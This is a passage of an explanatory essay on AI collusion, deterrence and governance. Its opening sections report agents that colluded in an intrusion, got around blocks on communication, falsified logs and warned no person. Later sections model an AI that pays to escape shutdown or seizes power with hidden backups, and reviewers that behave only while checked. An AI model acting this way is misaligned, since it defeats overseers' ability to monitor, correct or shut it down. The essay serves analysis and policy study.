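No agent warned a person, though a search of all the transcripts found three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. At least one raised an alarm on the message board, treating the other agents as the authority.

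People and outside systems ended the episode. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an external process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the first message. On 27 June, its staff had already traced unusual activity to agents using an earlier message board and advised that the test needn't stop. These delays support Brin's view that people are too slow. However, hundreds of AI agents saw the intrusion as it happened and told nobody, so their speed didn't help.

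### How far the incident settles the argument

Drexler's conditions explain much of what happened. The agents were similar, could write to each other freely, worked together for days and could see that others were doing the same. Their large number should have made collusion harder, but the intrusion didn't need every agent, so when one refused, the others could carry on. Large numbers protect people only if one defector can stop the scheme or alert somebody who can. OpenAI had also intended to block communication, but the agents got around that. An architecture that relies on limited communication channels has to keep communication limited even when agents look for other channels.

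The incident is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about rivals. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the activity to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, both OpenAI models. The agents had the same kind of task and weren't competing for a prize, so helping another agent rarely hurt their own chances. They may also have learned to cooperate in training. OpenAI says it trained the internal model while agents were already using an unsanctioned message board, and one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases. Habit could explain much of their behaviour, even if they never calculated what other minds would do. War on the Rocks likewise warns against assuming that agents that ended their own runs did so out of loyalty.

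The 90% figure is also not an estimate of how many agents in general would join an attack, because the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that ran. OpenAI chose the period under review and supplied the data. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and says its product monitoring would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

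The incident also didn't test Brin's proposal, since OpenAI offered no reward for reporting and some agents saw no way to report. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments had a reporting mechanism and a competitor to report, and they used the mechanism, often dishonestly. It would be easy to give the agents in any large deployment a way to contact a person directly and an instruction to use it. The July agents might have ignored it, but an agent with doubts could have reported them.

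Mixing developers may not be enough. In the Cournot market described earlier, pairs of models from different companies did not collude consistently more or less than pairs of copies. But the models stood to earn more by dividing the market, and they had no way to report each other. A better test would put agents from competing developers in one workplace and give them a way to report each other to people. It would vary what they gained by reporting, whether they could talk privately, and whether they shared a base model.

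### Why copies make poor watchdogs

A base model is the general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular jobs. As with AI judges, a reviewer built on the same base model as the coder it checks may share the coder's weaknesses, so their agreement is weak evidence that the work is sound. Törnberg points out that agents with different names may also share training data, and that rapid communication can spread an early mistake through the whole group before anyone questions it.

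The July agents, for example, concluded from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, yet agents spent days trying to get around one. Although there were a thousand of them, they raised little doubt about the conclusion because they drew on the same document and reasoned in similar ways. They were better at correcting claims they could test. When one agent wrongly predicted the time of the next system restart, others quickly rejected its theory.

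Correlation can ruin the fifty-reviewer calculation. Suppose that in a share r of cases all the reviewers act alike, as copies might, and in the rest they decide independently. The deception then survives with probability

0.9r + (1 − r) × 0.9⁵⁰.

At r = 0 this is about 0.5%, at r = 0.1 it is 9.5%, and at r = 0.5 it is 45%. Adding more copies barely helps, because the first term doesn't depend on the number of copies. An operator would gain much more by replacing some of the fifty with reviewers that fail for different reasons.

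The investigation had this problem too. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the incident. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They didn't see it lie but weren't confident that they would have noticed. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, apparently in small tests, so even a faithful analyst could not trust every log.

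Using another company's model as the analyst would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest. It would not have guaranteed independence, because developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes on the output of each other's models. An operator can measure how much two reviewers' errors overlap by planting known faults and counting how many both miss. If each reviewer misses 10% of the faults and their errors are independent, both should miss the same fault about 1% of the time. If that figure is 8%, the second reviewer catches only a fifth of the faults the first one misses. This test works for honest mistakes, but an operator would learn little from it about reviewers that recognise planted faults and behave well only while being checked.

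## Would mutual deterrence between AI systems be stable?

Mutual deterrence could restrain rival AI systems that don't collude, but theoretical work suggests that it requires fairly demanding conditions. In the main experiment on how language models respond to nuclear threats, the threats usually failed to make the other side back down.

### When defence looks like preparation for attack

A state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and everyone ends up less secure even if nobody wanted a war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of this security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage (the offence–defence balance) and whether rivals can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

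| | Rivals can tell the difference | Rivals can't tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | Safest: a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone | Preparations cause alarm, but both sides can still be secure |
| **Attack has the advantage** | Aggression may pay, but others get some warning | Most dangerous: each side has reason to strike first |

AI systems that search for software flaws are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A system that looks for flaws so its owner can fix them also produces a list of ways to break into other people's computers. Publishing the fixes would reassure rivals somewhat, but they couldn't be sure the owner had published all of them.

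The advantage may shift from the attacker to the defender as both get better at finding flaws. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that if each side can find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender that can find nearly every flaw is much safer.

For example, suppose a system has ten flaws, and each side has the same chance q of finding any one of them, independently of the other. The attacker needs a flaw that the defender has missed. Its chance of having one is

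1 − (1 − q(1 − q))¹⁰.

This is 61% when q is 0.1, 94% at 0.5, 61% at 0.9, and 9% at 0.99. If AI improved both sides at the same pace, attackers would therefore benefit first and defenders later. A balance that would be stable between very capable systems might break down before systems became that capable.

### The leader's head start

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main model is a race. It assumes that the first sufficiently capable AI wants power and will attack its rivals as soon as it can, and that a successful attack disables a rival permanently. Let A be the time needed to develop an attack, D the time needed to develop a defence, and L the time by which the second system lags behind the first. Both systems survive if

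A > L + D.

If A is smaller than L + D, the leader strikes before the defence is ready and becomes a singleton. The basic model assumes that both systems take the same time to become capable of attack or defence, so this time cancels out. Slower development therefore doesn't protect the second system unless it also changes A, L or D.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two sets of numbers, shown here in days.

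| | Lag (L) | Attack (A) | Defence (D) | Attack ready | Defence ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack, short lag | 15 | 30 | 3 | Day 30 | Day 18 | Both survive |
| Fast attack, long lag | 60 | 6 | 3 | Day 6 | Day 63 | Singleton |

They also allow for uncertainty by giving each time a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one or three days. The chance of a singleton is then about 0.3% in the first case and practically 100% in the second. But if the lag in the first case doubled to 30 days, the defence would be ready on day 33, three days too late.

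Nobody knows the real values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think it fairly likely that either the lag or the defence time will by itself exceed the attack time, which would be enough to produce a singleton. More developers at the frontier would shorten the lag, while sudden jumps in capability would lengthen it.

In a second version of the model, the leader chooses whether to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100 and continued peace at 60. If it thinks it has a 92% chance of winning, it will attack unless it values a failed attack below −400. If it thinks it has a 50% chance, any value below 20 deters it. If failure is no worse than peace, it has nothing to lose by attacking, however poor its chances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect attacks unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

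Uncertainty about who is ahead can make a leading AI more cautious. It has to consider that its attack may fail and that a stronger rival may already be preparing one, which gives it more reason to build a defence. Having more rivals also encourages caution, since a would-be singleton must defeat all of them. If it had an independent 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals, it would defeat all five only 33% of the time. But if the rivals all ran similar software, one attack might work against every one of them, and the extra rivals would add little protection.

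Inspections that show a rival's preparations are defensive would ease Jervis's dilemma, but they might also show the leader that it is ahead. Ideally, inspectors would confirm what a system is doing without revealing how capable it is, but this may be hard to arrange.

### The attacker's dilemma

People in computer security often complain of a "defender's dilemma", in which an attacker has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time. David Bianco, a security specialist, described the opposite, an "attacker's dilemma", in which an intruder has to get through every stage of an attack unnoticed while the defender has to notice it only once. If an attack takes 20 steps and each carries an independent 5% chance of detection, the defender has a 64% chance of detecting it.

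According to a 2026 argument that extends this idea to rival powers in general, peace among equals can last without a ruler if attackers expect to be caught and punished and to gain little. The argument draws on *Security Against Covert Adversaries* by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that a party follows the agreed procedure while trying to learn what it can, or that it will do anything at all. Aumann and Lindell added a party that is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. They defined a deterrence factor, ε, such that if a party cheats with probability p, the others catch it with probability at least εp.

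Suppose an undetected attack brings a gain G and a detected one brings a loss P. The attacker does better by keeping the peace if

εP > (1 − ε)G.

The loss has to be only a little over half the gain at 64% detection, but 19 times the gain at 5%. The logic is the same as for the marketplace fine, except that here the rivals have to impose the loss.

The argument works best if larger attacks are easier to detect. They usually leave more traces, and every human participant is a possible informer, though AI participants may not be. None of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion alerted a person. The argument also assumes that attackers calculate sensibly. Some act out of spite or grievance, and others misjudge their chances, so the cooperative powers need enough combined strength to withstand a few irrational attacks.

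The main objection is that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could escape all three restraints. It could build factories underground or in space, where rivals couldn't see them, and expand them quickly without human collaborators who might reveal the plan. It could then attack with a weapon nobody had prepared for. If it kept backups of itself out of reach, its rivals couldn't punish it effectively even if they survived. In the formula, hidden preparation lowers ε and secure backups lower P. If nobody is left to retaliate, P is zero and any gain makes the attack worthwhile.

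New weapons also weaken the more hopeful result in the polarity model, because the model describes a single race and each new kind of weapon could start another. If each race had a 0.3% chance of producing a singleton, as in the first example, the chance that at least one of 100 independent races would produce one is 26%.

The objection depends on how much a superintelligence could do in secret. Factories need energy and materials, and equally capable rivals would be looking for hidden ones. Deterrence seems more plausible among systems that are powerful but still rely on visible data centres and human workers. At that stage, they might agree to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, although each would have to trust the others not to build one first.

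### One system with a reason to attack

A single system might destabilize mutual deterrence. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) conjectures that if any one of several advanced AIs would lose nothing by seizing power, it could draw the others into conflict. Some would have to respond to its attack, and others might strike early because they expected one.

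The conjecture has no proof. It extends a result about one AI and one human authority that can shut it down. The AI earns 1 unit of reward per step while it runs, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. It can pay a one-time cost to take over and remove this risk. With a discount factor γ, which works like δ in the components trade, the takeover is worthwhile if it costs less than

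γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of being shut down at each step, the AI would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to escape that risk. People who foresee this have reason to shut it down first. Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off confronting them.

The formula also shows how a threat can provoke an attack. If the chance of shutdown rises from 1% to 10% per step, the limit rises from about 49 to about 90. A threat can deter the AI only if it depends on what the AI does, and this risk is the same however well the AI behaves.

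Saklakov also assumes that every attempted takeover succeeds, so rivals can never prevent one. If a failed attempt instead ends in shutdown and trying reduces the AI's reward by 1 unit, then with γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above about 52%. Rivals that could stop it half the time would therefore deter it. The conjecture is most plausible when deterrence has already failed, because the AI expects to gain even after taking its rivals' response into account. It is much less convincing for an AI that would like to seize power but expects its rivals to stop it.

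### Simulated nuclear crises

All these models assume that AI systems weigh threats and respond sensibly. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how language models behave when they threaten each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

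On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any move at the nuclear level, even a warning, carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made the move one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

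| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses against other models | 8–4 | 4–8 | 6–6 |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | None | One, by choice | Two, both by accident |
| Actions that matched its announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |

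At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This figure may slightly overstate actual use, because it counts every option above that level, including two that only threaten a larger strike.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, and after only 18% of those at or above the level of tactical use. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The most conciliatory move any model made, returning all forces to their starting positions, accounted for about 7% of choices.

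These percentages mostly measure whether threats can make an opponent back down during a crisis, which strategists call compellence. Deterrence is meant to prevent an attack, and its successes are harder to see because nothing happens. The results are therefore better evidence of how crises between these models escalate than of how often threats would prevent one.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns. Then, just after Gemini predicted a conventional attack, it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. This change in behavior fits the components trade example, where an agent that knows which week is the last has no future retaliation to fear. However, the scenarios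 with deadlines also differed in other ways, and some described defeat as national destruction, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change.

Being believed didn't guarantee peace either. Two copies of Claude found each other's statements credible, but their game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other but played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. The outcome depended on what each side believed the other would do. In open-ended games against other models, GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint encouraged its opponents to escalate.

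### How much the game itself encouraged escalation

Payne's rules and prompts gave the models reasons to be aggressive. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after either side had reached the level of tactical use. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their scores, though they could see how territory changed after each turn.

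The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both leaders were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another, the warning was that backing down would cause allies to desert. These warnings make it less surprising that no model made a concession. Gemini's talk of using its unpredictability as a weapon also partly echoed its briefing, which described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Payne replies that models given the same briefings behaved very differently, so the briefings can't explain everything.

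Nobody appears to have repeated the tournament with the same design. The closest comparison is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a large set of one-off questions. It asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 151 situations written by experts. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time and threatening to use them 8–22% of the time.

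These low rates don't necessarily contradict Payne's. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The remaining difference could come from the rules, the prompts, the choice of models, or each side's moves provoking the other. Jensen and colleagues can't measure that last effect because their scenarios have no opponent that responds.

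In tests of added pressure, telling a model that its state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Five of the eight models showed no significant change. The country mattered more, as the rate averaged 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese, and it notes that Payne ran his simulations only in English.

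The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is a problem for deterrence because each side needs some idea of how the other will respond. Payne's 21 games are too few to show how much of the difference between his models was due to such variation.

### From role-play to deployed systems

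A model that plays a Cold War leader may be imitating the strategists and novelists in its training data. It loses nothing when a fictional city is destroyed, just as the firms in the Cournot market lost no real money when they were fined. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed in some form to keeping those decisions under human control. His results are more relevant to models that advise officials, since an adviser that never suggests a concession could make a crisis worse.

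Unlike the models in the game, deployed agents also have tools, standing instructions and usually people who can stop them. They would be more likely to threaten a rival with a cyberattack or the loss of computing power than with missiles. The models Payne tested are no longer current, and later ones may behave differently. For these reasons, his 95% figure is a poor basis for estimating how often real AI systems would go to war.

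The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more useful to a developer, because an agent that stays calm in an open-ended test may not stay calm when it is about to lose and has no later turns. A developer can check this by testing the agent with its real tools and instructions in a closed copy of its working environment, instead of asking it to play a president. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't show how agents respond to threats in practice, because those agents acted against a real company but no rival was threatening to retaliate.

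## Can rival developers and states be bound by rules, or only by deterrence?

A government can fine a company that builds AI agents and does business on its territory, but nobody can fine a great power. A state that fears a rival's AI programme can threaten to attack it or seek an agreement that both sides can verify. The best-known plan for using threats, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), might slow a race between states, but without inspections it could also lead to attacks on harmless projects.

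### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on nuclear deterrence. They want to deter any state from using AI to gain lasting dominance over the others. A state might try this by handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take one year.

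Other states would have reason to fear such a project whether it succeeded or failed. If its owner kept control of the system, it might develop a weapon that cancels its rivals' nuclear deterrent, for example by revealing where their submarines are. If its owner lost control, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it gets that far, and they describe how an attack might escalate.

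| Step | What the attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read a developer's internal messages or break into its staff's phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt a training run, make chips fail more often, or steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Overt sabotage | Delete code, or launch cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or power plants |
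| Wider conflict | Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

A nuclear power that threatens retaliation would have to carry out its threat after being attacked, when retaliating may no longer benefit it. Under MAIM, a state acts while it can still stop a rival's AI project, so it benefits directly from carrying out its threat, which makes the threat easier to believe. But the state has to learn of the project in time, and an AI project is harder to detect than a nuclear attack.

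Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the project's owner would struggle to protect it, because no current defence can shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or bribed insiders could still get in. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

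### Spotting the right target

A data centre that trains a dangerous system can look just like one that trains a chatbot. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when states are more likely to miscalculate.

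Suppose 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and a state's spies flag 90% of these but also 10% of the harmless projects. They would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so if the state sabotaged every flagged project, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones. Developers of harmless AI would then have less reason to hold back, since restraint wouldn't protect them.

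Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They cite as a model the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a data centre's code on site and report only whether it was breaking agreed limits, which would protect trade secrets better than a human inspector could. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, only about 17% of attacks in the example would hit harmless projects. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI inspectors speculative, and both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspectors.

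States would also have to agree on what they forbid. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI only assists people. But the share of work that AI does could rise a few percentage points at a time, and each state would want to draw the line just beyond its own current project. To address this, they propose that states make it common knowledge that they are ready to sabotage rival projects, and spell out the steps of escalation in advance. A state would then know what its rival might do, but not exactly what would provoke it. They list defining these thresholds among the problems that need constant adjustment and have no final solution.

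An attack could also start a war. To lower this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large data centres far from cities and relying on cyberattacks where possible, since some leave few signs of a break-in. Training runs often fail on their own, so sabotage can look like an ordinary bug. However, if the victim mistakes it for one, the attack delays the project without deterring the next project. A victim that has learned to suspect sabotage could also mistake an ordinary bug for an attack, which could set off a crisis.

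These risks may not be worth taking if AI can't deliver dominance. The political scientist James Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, argues that AGI will leave nuclear powers as vulnerable to each other as before. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI can still protect itself and has less reason to bomb a data centre. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take nearly the opposite approach to MAIM by seeking to discourage conflict through a more resilient AI ecosystem. Under MAIM, though, that extra protection could recreate the security dilemma, because a rival might see it as the start of a bid for dominance.

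### When rivals would hold back

Rivals may also choose sabotage when neither trusts the other. Root (2026) modelled the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The model predicts that the two states will sabotage each other, even though their economies would grow most if both cooperated.

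Real states deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them something to lose. Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model this in *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, published in 2026 by the American research institute RAND. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, each state chooses whether to comply with an agreement to hold back, race openly, or cheat in secret. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

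The components trade gives a rough idea of how this works, though its payoffs aren't RAND's numbers. Holding back takes the place of honest trade, and racing in secret takes the place of cheating. Once one state catches the other, both race until AGI arrives. Let d be the chance of catching a cheat in each period, and δ the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived by the next one. Holding back is worthwhile if

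δ ≥ 1/(1 + d).

If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any period, the expected wait must be at least (1 + d)/d periods. The last column assumes that a period lasts six months.

| Chance of catching a cheat in each period | Shortest expected wait at which restraint holds | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 periods | 5.5 |
| 40% | 3.5 periods | 1.75 |
| 100% | 2 periods | 1 |

Better detection makes restraint last longer, but in this example even perfect detection can't sustain it once the states expect AGI within a year. RAND concludes more generally that as AGI seems to get closer, less time remains to punish a cheat. The example understates the problem because it leaves out whatever the winner would gain afterwards.

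RAND proposes linking what each state gets after AGI arrives to how it behaved before. For example, a treaty could promise every member a share of the economic gains but exclude any state proven to have cheated. But a state that reached AGI first by cheating might be strong enough to keep everything. The penalty would have to be one that the state could not block by then, perhaps using assets that other countries already held. RAND recommends preparing such measures early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up.

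Fear of disaster deters some secret projects. Suppose a project would bring a state a gain of 2 but carried a 5% chance of an accident in which it would lose 50. The expected loss of 2.5 is more than the gain, so a careful government would not pursue the project even if nobody was watching. This fear won't deter a government that thinks its project is safe and wants to be first, and RAND finds that only detection does.

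Restraint also depends on what each government knows about its own companies. A government can sign a treaty in good faith while a developer on its territory breaks it. OpenAI took eleven days to notice what its agents had been doing in the Hugging Face incident, so a government that relied on its reports would have known even less. RAND treats registers of computing power, licences, data centre audits and incident reports as part of national security because they produce the evidence that a rival would ask to see.

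Openness has to be worthwhile for both states. If one doubts that the other will ever open up, it has little reason to accept the burden of oversight, and both may stay opaque even though they would prefer a working agreement. In RAND's model, the state that finds transparency more burdensome determines whether restraint is possible. A state might therefore benefit from helping its rival build an inspection system, or from sharing one. The model shows which conditions matter, but not how close the United States and China are to meeting them.

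Verification lets states punish a proven breach instead of reacting to a suspicion. Suppose that a treaty limits the size of training runs, inspectors measure them, and a joint body announces whether a state has broken the limit. Other states could then use sabotage or a return to open racing as a sanction. They would still punish violators themselves, much as the buyers do in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott, but they would act on a shared verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states shut a project down together without attacking it. They dismiss a voluntary pause because each side would suspect the other of working in secret, and they don't expect states to keep a treaty that has no threat of force behind it.

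### Agents and chips that keep a treaty for you

Inspections can expose military and commercial secrets, which is one reason states resist them. *Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea of law-following AI to international agreements and suggests building some of the enforcement into the agents themselves. A state's agents would carry out its instructions but refuse any that broke a particular treaty. The article calls this a self-executing commitment, because the state wouldn't have to decide each time whether to comply.

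For example, two states might ban cyberattacks on each other's power grids. A treaty-following agent would then refuse an official's order to prepare such an attack, even in a crisis. The article suggests similar limits on AI research that moves too fast for people to control and on agents that help plan coups. Under its proposal, if an agent broke the treaty anyway, the state that deployed it would be held responsible.

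An agent might also follow a treaty's wording while defeating its purpose. The article proposes that agents apply the standard rules for interpreting treaties, in the Vienna Convention, which require a good-faith reading in light of the treaty's purpose. It also proposes writing special rules into the treaty and setting up a tribunal to settle disputes.

A state could show its treaty-following agents to inspectors and run a different set in secret. Its rival would need proof of which agents the state was using for which jobs, so some intrusive monitoring would remain. Developers also can't yet guarantee that an agent will follow a treaty or domestic law. The article's proposal is conditional on solving these technical, legal and political problems. Even if they were solved, a state's soldiers and programmers could still break the treaty without AI, though more slowly.

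Special chips could provide some of the missing proof of compliance. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with an extra "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could certify what the chip had been used for, or block uses that broke agreed rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the chip would disable itself.

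Each side would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the design, much as people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every chip, and that the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. In their example, this raises the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open.

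Inspectors would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random sample of about one finished device in every thousand and testing it thoroughly. If an attacker slips n compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of detection is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices, 10% for 100 and 0.1% for one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against secret large-scale training, which takes many chips, but a poor one against theft, because Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. They would supplement sampling with cameras, on-site inspectors from each bloc and random distribution of the chips.

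A harder problem is that a state could use chips without guarantee processors, from a stockpile or a secret factory. Aarne and Petrie would register chip factories, data centres and the remaining ordinary chips, and expect intelligence agencies to look for violations. They assume that the threat of retaliation will enforce the rules once a violation is found. So guarantee processors can make cheating easier to detect, but states would still need to deter each other from it.

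### Who can punish a developer today

In early December 2026, most of the measures that people discuss as ways to control AI developers contain no penalty at all.

| Measure | Who can punish whom | Largest penalty | Latest development |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The power to fine began in August 2026 |
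| Laws in California and New York | State authorities can seek penalties from large developers | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | New York's law takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Nobody | None | First deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, though they can raise an alarm | Bad publicity | Part of the accord |
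| Scientists' letter | Nobody, because it is a proposal | None | Published on 13 October |
| US–China dialogue | Neither state can punish the other under it | None | The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November |

The size of a fine matters as much for developers as it did for the traders in the marketplace. Under the EU's law, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the developer expected a 50% chance of paying the full amount, the fine would deter breaches worth up to €300 million to it. At the same odds, California's $1 million fine would deter only breaches worth less than $500,000. That is very little for a company such as Anthropic, which many on Wall Street expect to be worth more than $2 trillion when it goes public, according to the journalist David Sanger (2026).

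California's law, SB 53, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so a breach leaves a public record even if the fine is small. It doesn't require an outside audit. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Whether she is right depends on how readily the Commission fines providers, because a provider that expects only warnings has little to fear.

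The American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, lists the accord's four layers as internal controls, internal teams, external auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Sanger reports that Donald Trump said, "They're really going to be policing each other." Trump also called the accord "morally binding".

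The text is much weaker than that. It says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" put the four layers in place, and it uses "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by someone who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord alone meets none of these requirements, and it doesn't change the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing more powerful systems.

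Under the accord, each company monitors itself, hires its own auditor and reports to a committee of its own board. The companies don't police each other, which would require a way to inspect competitors and some means of punishing them. Nvidia could hurt the other signatories by refusing to sell them chips, but the accord doesn't require this, and Nvidia would lose its best customers.

The accord has become more specific since then. On 3 December, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. Outsiders can check whether a company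 has met these deadlines, but a company that misses one still faces no penalty.

Embedded evaluators could make the auditing more credible. These outside experts would work inside a company while it develops its models and could raise an alarm if they saw something going wrong. Sanger compares them to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors, but notes that those inspectors come from countries around the world. An evaluator whom the company chooses and can dismiss has less freedom to speak. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote about the idea in an essay before it became part of the accord, but it isn't among the December deadlines that CNA reports. Outside testing became easier in one respect on 11 October, when the Trump administration lifted its block on American developers giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

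Two days later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough. According to CNA, they asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They also want developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign and has blamed the recent incidents mainly on poor engineering, but that would also be a good reason for containment standards. A body with a register but no power to impose fines would depend on governments to act on what it found.

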